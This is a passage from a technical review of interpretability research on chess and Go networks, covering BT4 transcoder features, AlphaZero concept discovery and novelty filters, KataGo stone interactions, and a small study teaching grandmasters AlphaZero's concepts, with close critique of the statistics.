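### Checking the features against chess rules

Lin and colleagues tested their descriptions by writing rules for 21 features and measuring how well each rule matched the squares where the feature was active. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
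| Opponent's knight | 100 | 100 |
| Player's own pawn | 100 | 100 |
| Piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| Destination of the network's top move | 99.2 | 78.7 |
| Checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| Check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5 | 11.6 |
| Square for checkmate by the player's queen or rook | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| Possible check by the opponent's rook or queen within two moves | 98.3 | 39.5 |

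The perfect scores for piece detectors are the least informative, because BT4's input already encodes which piece is on each square and a first-layer feature can copy it. The model that Karvonen and colleagues studied instead had to compute the piece positions from a list of moves.

The tactical features reveal more about what the network has learned, but their descriptions are less certain. Low recall can mean that a feature represents a narrower case than the rule describes. The feature for checkmate threats, for example, responds to only a tenth of them, and the network may use other features for the rest. Low precision is a bigger problem, because about a third of the activations fit some other description. Some rules are also weaker than the labels they are meant to confirm. The rule for the checkmate feature in the table requires only that a queen or rook can give check on the square.

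Three chess players also rated features and neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The attention features might have scored higher if the raters had been shown which squares each activation came from. On this evidence, the dictionary is much easier to read than the neurons. But the raters also scored complexity, and transcoder features averaged only 2.25, so much of what the raters found consistent was fairly simple.

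### The mate in one and the pawn on g2

In the main case study, White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7. White can checkmate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 (fxg7+) and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7 (Qxd7).

To find out which features affect these probabilities, Lin and colleagues steered the original network with one feature at a time:

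$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,a\,w$$

Here $a$ is how active the feature is, and $w$ is the direction it writes to. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution. For each candidate move, they kept the 200 features with the largest effects and linked two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than 10%. They call the resulting diagram a reasoning pathway.

The checkmate works because the bishop guards h7, so Black's king can't capture the queen. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection in all three lowers the probability of Qxh7+ to 23.4%. Pushing the features to the opposite of their normal values ($\alpha = -2$) lowers it to 0.7%, but the drop from blocking is a better estimate of what they normally contribute. Other parts of the network probably carry the same information.

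Black's knight also blocks the rook on f7 from guarding h7. A feature that Lin and colleagues describe as rook protection along a rank is active on the knight's square but not on h7. When they copied its activation to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn, the probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.3%. However, their written rule for this feature mentions an opponent's knight, so the feature may respond only to protected knights. In that case, its absence from h7 would not indicate that the pawn is unprotected.

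The first-layer feature that detects the player's own pawns has the largest effect. The table compares removing this feature on g2 with taking the pawn off the board. Probabilities are in percent.

| Move | Original | No pawn on g2 | No pawn feature on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (checkmate) | 28.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| fxg7+ | 35.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Qxd7 | 26.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the missed mate to the network overestimating White's defensive stability. The g2 pawn protects the queen on h3. Removing the pawn feature reduces a later feature for queen trades by 37%, and this later feature is more active when the queen is protected. They suggest that, without the pawn feature, the network treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it.

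The paper's own test supports this explanation only weakly. Setting the queen-trade feature to the opposite of its normal value raises Qxh7+ by 3.6 percentage points, a small part of the 62-point gain. It also raises Qxd7 by 2.0 points, whereas removing the pawn feature almost eliminates that move. So detecting the g2 pawn clearly matters, but most of how this leads to the missed mate remains unexplained. The network's strong reaction to losing the pawn is also reasonable, since the queen would lose its protection. The case resembles the late shift toward safe moves in the forgotten puzzles, but one position can't show that the cause is the same.

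An auditor could have found the importance of the g2 pawn by removing pieces from the board one at a time, without any dictionary. The dictionary is more useful for tracing how the network gets from the position to its move. Another position has the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 as in the look-ahead experiments. There, rook-attack features are active on h4 while the network chooses the knight move, and an attention feature in the last layer carries this information to g6. This supports the earlier evidence of learned look-ahead, which came from a different Leela network, and shows in more detail how the information travels.

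### Separate features for separate moves

To see whether candidate moves depend on the same features, Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. Path overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

If the sets share 13 features, the overlap is 13/187, or about 7%.

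| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% |
| Top two moves within 20 percentage points | 8.39% |
| Top two moves by the same piece | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

The network therefore computes its leading candidate moves largely in parallel, with different features for each. Removing a feature also affects later features for the same move much more than later features for the other move. Some of this separation comes from the architecture, because the final step scores each move from its own starting and destination squares. By the last layer, nearly all the influence on a move comes from those two squares.

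Low overlap lets an auditor study the reasons for one move without analyzing every alternative, but those reasons may not explain why the network did not choose a better move. The measure also counts all features equally, although a few shared ones can be decisive. For example, the pawn feature on g2 changed the probabilities of all three candidate moves in the mate-in-one position.

### How much the features leave out

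Coverage depends first on how well the replacements reproduce the original steps. Lin and colleagues report an explained variance above 0.6 for every transcoder and attention replacement. Explained variance is the same measure as the $r^2$ used for probes, so the worst replacement misses up to 40% of the variation in the original step's output. Attention in the middle layers is the hardest to reproduce.

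These figures measure each step separately, not how well BT4 would play with all 30 replacements running together, when errors in early layers would affect later ones. The case studies avoid that problem by changing the original network, but a pathway still can't include anything the dictionary failed to capture. Explained variance also gives more weight to large activations than to important ones. A hidden aim, such as a slight preference for keeping the queen, could easily be in the missing part.

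Few of the features have names. Only 21 have written rules, about one in 23,000, and these were selected from the interpretable ones. In a single position, up to 30 features are active on each of 64 squares at each of 30 steps, for a total of up to 57,600 activations, while a pathway keeps 200 features. The published results therefore explain some influential parts of some decisions but can't rule out a flaw elsewhere in the network.

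### Unreadable features and weaker readers

Some features remained unreadable, including "dense" ones that are active on a large share of inputs. Lin and colleagues list several possible reasons. The network may be opaque, the replacement may have reconstructed a step badly, or the concept may need several dimensions while each feature has only one. People may also fail to recognise what the positions have in common. In every case, a person sees a set of boards with no obvious pattern, so the researchers can't tell whether the cause is a concept foreign to humans, a flaw in the method or the reader's own limits.

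Further tests could narrow this down. If a second dictionary trained from a different random start doesn't contain the feature, the feature may well be an artifact of the method. If it recurs and removing it reliably weakens the network's play, it probably represents something useful, and a stronger player may be able to identify it. If nobody can describe it, that still wouldn't prove that no description exists.

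The three raters had chess ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, and BT4 without search won all five of its games against the strongest. A feature that separates good sacrifices from bad ones might look inconsistent to players who can't tell them apart, so the average scores may underestimate how consistent the network's more advanced features are. The scores may also be too high, since a rater could see a familiar rook threat in every example and miss the subtler condition that activates the feature. Comparing the strongest and weakest raters' scores for the same features would show how much depends on chess skill, but the published figures are averages.

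Players weaker than the network can still follow some of its strong moves. In one position, BT4 gives a probability of 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, which is the only move that keeps White's advantage and which the 2100-rated annotator might have missed. The pathway includes features for opening a file for a rook, a later queen check and the development of a bishop. A club player can understand each of these once it is labelled. The difficulty was in combining them, and the example contains no concept that humans lack.

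### Automated scores and labels

Half a million features are too many to label by hand, so researchers often use a language model. They show the model examples that activate a feature, and it writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict which new examples will activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

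A high automated interpretability score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random parameters. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for larger models. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, so they were easy to describe. In the trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the scores didn't capture that difference.

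In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. Dictionaries with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as effective at changing a model's behaviour.

Board games look better in this respect. Karvonen and colleagues found a large gap between trained and random networks, and Heap and colleagues suggest that chess concepts such as forks may not be rare and separate in the raw data the way many words are. Features also had specific effects in Maia-2, where Jiao and colleagues improved the moves far more by strengthening relevant features than by strengthening random ones. Lin and colleagues report no comparison with a copy of BT4 with random weights. Such a comparison would be especially useful for the simpler features.

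Scores based on human annotations seem more reliable. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that such scores clearly separate trained dictionaries from untrained and random ones. This is a reason to prefer the written chess rules to automated descriptions, but relying on annotations limits the test to concepts that people can already annotate.

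There is no good evidence yet that newer AI systems can label chess features reliably. Lin and colleagues write that language models still struggle to do so, even when given the board and the active squares, but give no scores to show how far the models fall short. GPT-5-mini did well on a related task in *C²R* (2026), matching human judgements 97.3% of the time when it predicted whether a description fitted new examples. But those examples were ordinary text, and judging a description is easier than finding one.

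*From Input to Output* (2026) presents an AI agent that gathers its own evidence about what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. The agent outperforms simpler methods on language-model features, though the paper calls reliable interpretation an open problem. *DECODE* (2026) warns that feature descriptions can be unfaithful even when each feature looks fine by itself. For example, two features might both respond to mathematical terms, with no meaningful difference between the terms that activate each.

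Chess would be a good place to test these systems, because a model could write each description as a program and run it on millions of positions. This would measure each description's precision and recall without another model's judgement. It would work only for features whose meaning a person or model can express as a rule about the board.

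## Concepts with no human counterpart

A feature that nobody can express as a rule about the board may represent an idea people have never had a word for, a familiar idea in an unfamiliar role, or an idea people could not understand even with help. Lomasov and colleagues called the deeper layers of their chess transformer "alien" because human concepts were harder to read there with probes. That is evidence about which human concepts the probes missed, but it doesn't identify any concept the network uses instead.

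### Why people may lack a concept

Some concepts have no name, but people can learn them from examples. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), compares them to the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent. English speakers can still get a sense of it from words like "cosiness" and "warmth".

One possible chess example is a position where White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. According to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The paper describes the underlying concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but cautions that any short label oversimplifies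 it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that game-playing programs have produced new ideas that changed how expert communities approach their games.

In other cases, the network uses a familiar concept differently than people do. Every chess player knows how to advance a pawn on the edge of the board, for example, but analysts noticed how readily AlphaZero does it. Schut and colleagues also found that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. An auditor could probe successfully for every concept involved and still predict the wrong move, because the network weighs those concepts in an unfamiliar way.

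The boundary between a new concept and a new use of old ones is not sharp. A fork is just one piece making two attacks at once, but players treat it as a concept because it recurs and helps them find moves. Any description of a new idea will also sound somewhat familiar, since it has to use existing words. A practical test is whether people who have learned several known ideas as a unit find moves in new positions that people who know only the separate ideas would miss.

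A concept would be beyond human grasp if people couldn't apply it to new positions however they were taught. AlphaGo's move 37 may be an example, since Kim remarked that Go players still don't know how to generalise it. But we can't tell from a single move whether the idea is too hard for them or they have seen too few examples.

### Choosing positions and comparing lines

Schut and colleagues developed a method to find concepts in AlphaZero without human labels. It starts with positions in which the last stage of training changed AlphaZero's choice of move. According to Schut's thesis, the researchers generated 1,308 games from a wide range of openings and compared two late versions of AlphaZero, both stronger than any human and 75 Elo points apart. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions preferred different moves and the stronger version evaluated the results of those moves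 differently. They then looked for a concept in each position.

Both the preprint and the thesis put the stronger version's expected score at 0.68. The standard Elo formula gives a lower figure:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-75/400}} \approx 0.61$$

A score of 0.68 would require a gap of about 131 points. The method works the same way with either figure, but the small gap means the stronger version may well be wrong in some of the disagreements. McGrath and colleagues also found that separately trained copies of AlphaZero strongly preferred different opening replies that experts consider about equally good. Requiring the evaluation to differ should remove many such matters of taste, although the stronger version supplies the only evaluation.

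The selection also leaves out anything both versions have learned. Since the weaker version is already superhuman, that could include much machine-unique knowledge. The method can therefore find examples of such knowledge but can't estimate how much there is.

For each position, the researchers run AlphaZero's tree search and compare the line it prefers with inferior lines from the same tree, ignoring pairs that the search rates about equally. The preferred line may increase something, such as the activity of White's pieces, or prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places this approach among methods that find concepts by contrasting pairs of examples. Such methods are attractive for superhuman systems because nobody has to label the examples.

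The next step is to find a direction in activation space that separates the lines. Let $z_t^+$ be a layer's activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activations at the same depth in an inferior line that branches off at step $j$. For a plan that increases a concept, the researchers look for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v\cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

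As in the linear probes, minimising the total size of the weights, $\lVert v\rVert_1$, pushes most of them to zero. $T$ is the length of the line, and $\tilde{T}$, usually $T-5$, is the last step at which an inferior line may branch off. The inequality reverses for a plan that prevents something. A vector of zeros satisfies every constraint as printed and has the smallest possible norm, so the working version must require some margin, such as the left side exceeding the right by at least 1.

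As an invented example, suppose a layer has three activations. Subtracting an inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 1, 0) at one depth and (2, −1, 1) at another. With a margin of 1, the solution is (0.5, 0, 0). The first activation separates the lines at both depths, whereas a positive weight on the second would increase the separation at one depth and reduce it at the other.

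The real layers are much larger. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, and one position normally supplies far fewer comparisons. With so many weights, some vector will almost always separate the lines, even if they differ only in details specific to that position. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known ideas or apply to only one position, so they filter them.

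The method recovers concepts that people already know. In tests with labelled positions, vectors from layer 19 satisfied 99% of the constraints on new positions for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Adding a strategic theme's vector to the activations also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, especially when the vector had scored well on new positions. Ten examples were often enough to learn a vector for a piece. Finding new concepts is harder because there are no labels and each search starts from a single position.

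### Teaching a weaker network

The first filter tests whether a vector represents something another network can learn. Schut and colleagues search AlphaZero's games for what they call the concept's prototypes, other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from an inferior one.

As a student, they use an earlier version of AlphaZero from the same training run. They choose the latest version that agrees with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then train the student on some of the prototypes to reduce

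$$\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\ \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the policy's list of move probabilities in position $x$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. After 50 passes through the training prototypes, the researchers count how often the student picks AlphaZero's move on prototypes it hasn't seen.

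Students taught with prototypes do better on this test than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, AlphaZero needed between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of ordinary self-play training to reach the same level. The students therefore learn something that applies to new positions, which they could not learn from a vector that fitted only one position.

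It is less clear that the students learn one specific concept. Students taught with prototypes also improve more on random positions than students taught with random positions do. Prototypes may be better teaching material in general, perhaps because their plans are clearer. In the thesis, Schut runs a stricter control for two concepts, teaching students the prototypes of one concept and testing them on others. The students improve more on statistically related concepts than on unrelated ones. This supports the idea that the lessons differ in content, but two concepts are a small sample.

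This stage removes 97.6% of the candidates, which the journal paper and the thesis both attribute to the rule for choosing the student. If so, most candidates may have failed because no suitable student lacked the concept, rather than because teaching failed. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of AlphaZero's concepts another network could learn.

The filter also favors agreement with AlphaZero, whether or not the moves are good. If AlphaZero made the same kind of mistake in many positions, a student could pass by learning the mistake. A student could also pass by learning a harmless quirk, such as the slight preference for keeping the queen in the earlier example. This is a weakness for anyone who wants new chess knowledge, but it could help an auditor who is looking for unintended aims. The auditor would still miss a preference that both versions of AlphaZero share if it never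 made them disagree about a move.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is meant to remove concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and ran all of them through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they used a standard technique called singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the activations vary. A concept's novelty score compares how well the two sets of directions can reconstruct its vector:

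$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,u_i^{H}\Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,u_i^{A}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

The $u_i^H$ are the directions from human games, the $u_i^A$ are those from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is how many of each the reconstruction may use. If the human directions leave an error of 0.40 and AlphaZero's leave 0.35, the score is 0.05. A concept passes if its score is positive, however small, for every $k$ tested.

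This filter removes another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 in every 1,000 original candidates survive both filters ($0.024 \times 0.729 \approx 0.0175$).

The novelty score is biased toward AlphaZero's games because the researchers derived the concept vectors from those games. Directions from the same games would probably reconstruct the vectors somewhat better even if the concepts were familiar. One could measure this effect by using the same method to extract well-known concepts, such as king safety, from AlphaZero's games and checking how many pass the novelty filter. If most did, the filter would mainly reflect where a vector came from.

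The score uses activations from AlphaZero's network to compare the positions that occur in the two sets of games, so it doesn't measure what people know. An idea that grandmasters understand could look new because opponents avoid the positions where it applies. Conversely, a new idea made up of directions that are common in human games would look familiar. Schut and colleagues chose this narrower but more objective measure because, they say, judging novelty from a human point of view is partly subjective.

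### The difference in rank

Schut and colleagues also compared the two sets of games by rank, the number of independent directions that the activations span. They used rank informally as a stand-in for the number of concepts. Layer 19 is the last before the network splits, layers 20 and 21 lead to the value head, and layer 23 leads to the policy.

| Rank of the activations | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
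|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than human games at layer 19 (5.2%) and 227 more at layer 23 (3.5%). The researchers rejected the explanation that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions, because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human ones.

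The input rank can't rule this out, however, because it doesn't count new combinations of familiar elements. Suppose that human games contain positions with feature A or feature B but never both, while AlphaZero's games also contain positions with both. Both sets of inputs have rank 2. If the network has a neuron that is active only when A and B occur together, the network's activations have rank 2 for the human games and rank 3 for AlphaZero's. The extra dimension reflects a combination of two familiar features, which may or may not be a useful concept.

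Rank also doesn't measure the number of concepts, because superposition can fit several concepts into fewer dimensions, as in the earlier example of a pin, a fork and a passed pawn in two dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if later computations can read them only through weighted sums. The 412 dimensions could therefore correspond to many new concepts or to none, and new concepts could also lie entirely within the 7,857 dimensions that human games span.

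The difference in rank doesn't give the number of dimensions unique to AlphaZero's games. If the two sets of positions together had a rank of 9,000, AlphaZero's games would add 1,143 dimensions to the human ones, and human games would add 731 to AlphaZero's, but the difference in rank would still be 412. Computing the combined rank would be an easy way to find the number unique to AlphaZero's games.

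Comparing human games with other human games would show whether 5% is large. Two random samples of grandmaster games may differ by 1% or by 6%, and games from different eras may differ more. The sample size is also less reassuring than the researchers suggest. The sample's 17,184 positions are enough to reach the maximum rank of 16,384, but the measured rank might still rise with more positions.

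The difference in rank gave Schut and colleagues a sensible reason to search layers 19 and 23. But it is too ambiguous to count as evidence of superhuman knowledge, although the journal paper also presents it that way.

### Linearity and single concepts

The method assumes that each concept corresponds to one direction in activation space, which is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes two common versions. In the first, each feature has its own direction. The second also requires that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends that any claim of linear representation specify the model, the location in it, the feature and the data used to test it.

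*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim that all features are linear is almost certainly false for language models, but it also finds ample evidence that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. AlphaZero is a different kind of network, but some of its features could also be nonlinear. Researchers have gathered most of the evidence for linearity by looking for concepts they could already name, so it is less certain that concepts outside human vocabulary are linear.

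A single direction could miss a chess rule that depends on the stage of the game. Bishops on opposite colours usually help the attacker while the queens are on the board, but they help the defender in many endgames. Because a direction computes a weighted sum, it can capture this rule only if an earlier layer has already combined the bishops with the stage of the game. Otherwise, it can't count the same bishops in opposite ways.

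Minimising the sum of the weights also assumes that a concept involves few activations. If the layer uses superposition instead, the sparsest vector that separates two lines might pick out a few neurons that happen to differ between those lines and miss most of the concept.

The method also looks for one concept per plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. Suppose a plan weakens the enemy king's pawns and gains space. A vector might represent either idea or a mixture, and any of these could distinguish the plan from an inferior line. Contrasting the plan with several inferior lines makes a mixture less likely but can't rule it out, especially if the two ideas usually occur together in AlphaZero's games.

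### What one discovered concept looks like

The concept that Schut and colleagues describe in most detail illustrates the difficulty. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to develop White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, then retreats it to e3. White has used an extra turn to get Black's pawn to h6.

The pawn on h6 matters in one of the lines AlphaZero calculated. White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six, and then continues developing pieces. White would be lost without the pawn, but with it Black's king is vulnerable and White is better.

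This example seems to use familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. Players have long used bishop moves to provoke pawn weaknesses, and the grandmaster called this one "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis and explained how the h6 pawn would help White's attack. The unusual part is connecting a small weakness with a long-term queen sacrifice.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn to b4 even though its king is on b1, behind the pawn. The plan gains space and opens lines against Black's king. The grandmaster could describe this plan too but called the pawn advance "not natural".

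Schut and colleagues concede that what the two puzzles have in common may not be immediately clear. They suggest that both involve plans that improve the player's pieces, restrict the opponent's and exploit tactical weaknesses. That description would fit a large share of strong chess moves, so it wouldn't help predict which positions the concept applies to. The vector may represent something precise that the description doesn't capture, or a mixture of several things.

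To narrow this down, the researchers built a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to human-labelled ones. They used regression to test whether the strength of one concept in a position predicts the strength of another, and drew a link if the relationship was statistically significant. This concept has strong links to space and to recapturing pieces, which is consistent with the puzzles. But the graph contains 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29%, so a link to space does little to distinguish this concept from the others. Researchers can use the links as a starting point, but they still have to work out a description of the concept themselves.

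### Unexplained patterns in Go

Go researchers have also asked professional players to interpret what a network computes. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, studied the value network of KataGo, an open-source program that has defeated top players. They tried to break down its evaluation of a board into contributions from groups of stones.

They measure the evaluation $v$ as the log odds that White wins. To find out what a group of stones $S$ contributes beyond its parts, they remove stones in every possible combination and compute

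$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

Here $x_T$ is the board after removing the stones under study that are not in $T$, and $|S|$ is the number of stones in $S$. In an invented example with two stones, White's log odds are 0.2 with neither stone, 0.5 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second and 1.5 with both. The interaction is $1.5 - 0.5 - 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8$, so together the stones add 0.8 more to White's log odds than the sum of their separate effects. A second type of interaction covers cases where any one stone of a group is enough to produce the effect.

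The number of combinations doubles with each stone, so Zhou and colleagues analysed ten stones per board, five of each colour, and treated the rest as fixed background. This still requires evaluating 1,024 versions of each board. They usually needed 100 to 250 interactions to explain the evaluation of a single board, which they considered too many to teach. They therefore looked for smaller groups that appear in many interactions, and gave each group $T$ a score:

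$$\varphi(T) = \sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(S) + I_{\text{or}}(S)\bigr]$$

A group of three stones receives three fifths of the effect of any five-stone interaction that contains it. A positive score favours White.

The researchers annotated 50 groups with guidance from professional players. Some scores made sense to the professionals. In one game, adding a particular white stone to a group lowered its score, and they agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other scores confused them. In the same game, a group of three stones scored 1.00 in White's favour, while a group sharing two of those stones scored −1.15. From an even position, these scores would correspond to winning probabilities of about 73% and 24% for White. In another case, replacing one stone in a group of four changed the score from 1.34 to −1.71.

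These patterns could be knowledge that the professionals lack, mistakes by KataGo, or artefacts of the method. Artefacts are a serious possibility because the method removes stones, which creates boards that would never occur in a game. Zhou and colleagues found that KataGo's evaluation levels off when one colour has many more stones than the other, which produced spurious complex interactions. They corrected for this with an adjustable offset for each level of imbalance. They also divided the evaluation between the two types of interaction in whatever way gave the simplest result, and a different criterion could produce different patterns from the same network.

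The close match between the interactions and KataGo's evaluations doesn't prove that the interactions reflect real structure. If all interactions are included, the first formula guarantees that they add up to the output of any function, even one with random outputs. The small number of large interactions is better evidence of real structure, although the method is designed to find solutions with few large interactions.

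The professionals may also have been judging something other than what the score measures. A player judges three stones by what they do on the board. The score counts only interactions that contain all three stones and gives the group a share of each, so a group can have a negative score even if adding its stones to the board would help White.

Further tests could distinguish between these explanations. If the pattern disappears when researchers move stones to neutral points instead of removing them, it is probably an artefact. If it remains but a deep search from the same position contradicts KataGo's evaluation, KataGo is probably wrong. If the search agrees and the pattern also improves predictions on other boards, that is some evidence that it reflects knowledge. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, three-stone interactions transfer to a second board while an eight-stone interaction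 does not, but this doesn't establish that the confusing patterns transfer. The professionals were also co-authors of the paper, so other strong players might explain what confused them.

### Evidence for a concept beyond human grasp

Neither study shows that people can't grasp a concept. Zhou and colleagues report confusion but no attempt to teach the patterns. Schut and colleagues' filter selects concepts that a weaker network can learn, but these may still be hard for a person. In their preprint, they consider that some of the concepts may be too difficult for people.

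To make a convincing case that a concept has no human counterpart, researchers would first have to show that the concept is real. Otherwise, people might fail to learn it simply because there is nothing to learn. The concept should reappear when researchers use a different method or a separately trained network, and removing it should make the network play worse. A weaker program that learns it should also win more games, which is a stricter test than matching AlphaZero's moves.

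Researchers would then have to show that strong players can't learn the concept under good conditions. Schut and colleagues gave their four grandmasters limited time, and suggest letting future participants try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Players should also study a comparison concept that is equally hard for the weaker program. If they learned the comparison concept but made no progress on the other, lack of time or motivation would be a less likely explanation.

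If people failed to learn a concept, the way they failed would matter. A Go player might understand each of 200 interactions on a board but be unable to add them up during a game, and a computer could do that addition. A concept would be further beyond human understanding if it had no parts that people could understand separately. Even then, the failure would apply only to the teaching methods the researchers had tried, and someone might later find a simpler description.

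## Teaching machine concepts to human experts

Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters could learn concepts extracted from AlphaZero. All four had held a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess. The concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them through examples.

### Three phases and 103 answers

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a position illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

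The 2023 preprint reports percentages. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, also gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 → 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 → 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 → 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 → 44 |
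| Total (derived) | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The journal version has 15 puzzles for the fourth grandmaster, one fewer than the preprint. A score of 7 out of 15 is 47%, but the paper still lists that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's score of 7 out of 16.

All four players improved, but the whole gain is 11 puzzles, five of them from one player. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the shares of correct answers before and after, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the numbers of puzzles, the usual 95% confidence interval for the improvement is

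$$p_2 - p_1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} \approx 0.22 \pm 0.18$$

The true gain could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 40 percentage points. This interval is calculated from the published counts and treats all 103 answers as independent. One player's answers on the same concept probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

The journal version reports a more precise estimate, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is hard to reconcile with the other results. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Since every change is a whole number of puzzles and the changes add up to 11, the standard error can't be below about 0.32. Even at that value, the gain would be statistically significant by the usual standard. A sign test, which ignores the size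 of the changes, gives weaker evidence of a gain, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two occurs by chance about 11% of the time. The journal version calls the study a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

### A concept learned and a concept missed

The paper's main example of successful teaching is the concept with the bishop move to g5, which provokes a pawn to h6. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, which involves giving up material for space, for example with a pawn move to a4. Chess players have long known that space can be worth material, so the grandmaster probably had difficulty judging when the exchange is good.

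Four puzzles are too few to tell which concepts people can learn. A player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would score zero out of four and then at least two out of the next four about 8% of the time. Across 13 concepts, luck alone would produce that pattern about once.

A grandmaster can also answer wrongly despite having some of the relevant knowledge. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as a possible influence, since players could name AlphaZero's move during their analysis and still choose another.

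### Whether matching AlphaZero shows understanding

The study has no control group. When the researchers taught weaker networks, they compared the concept's prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The players may have learned that in these puzzles the natural move is usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely for top players, who routinely look for unusual ideas.

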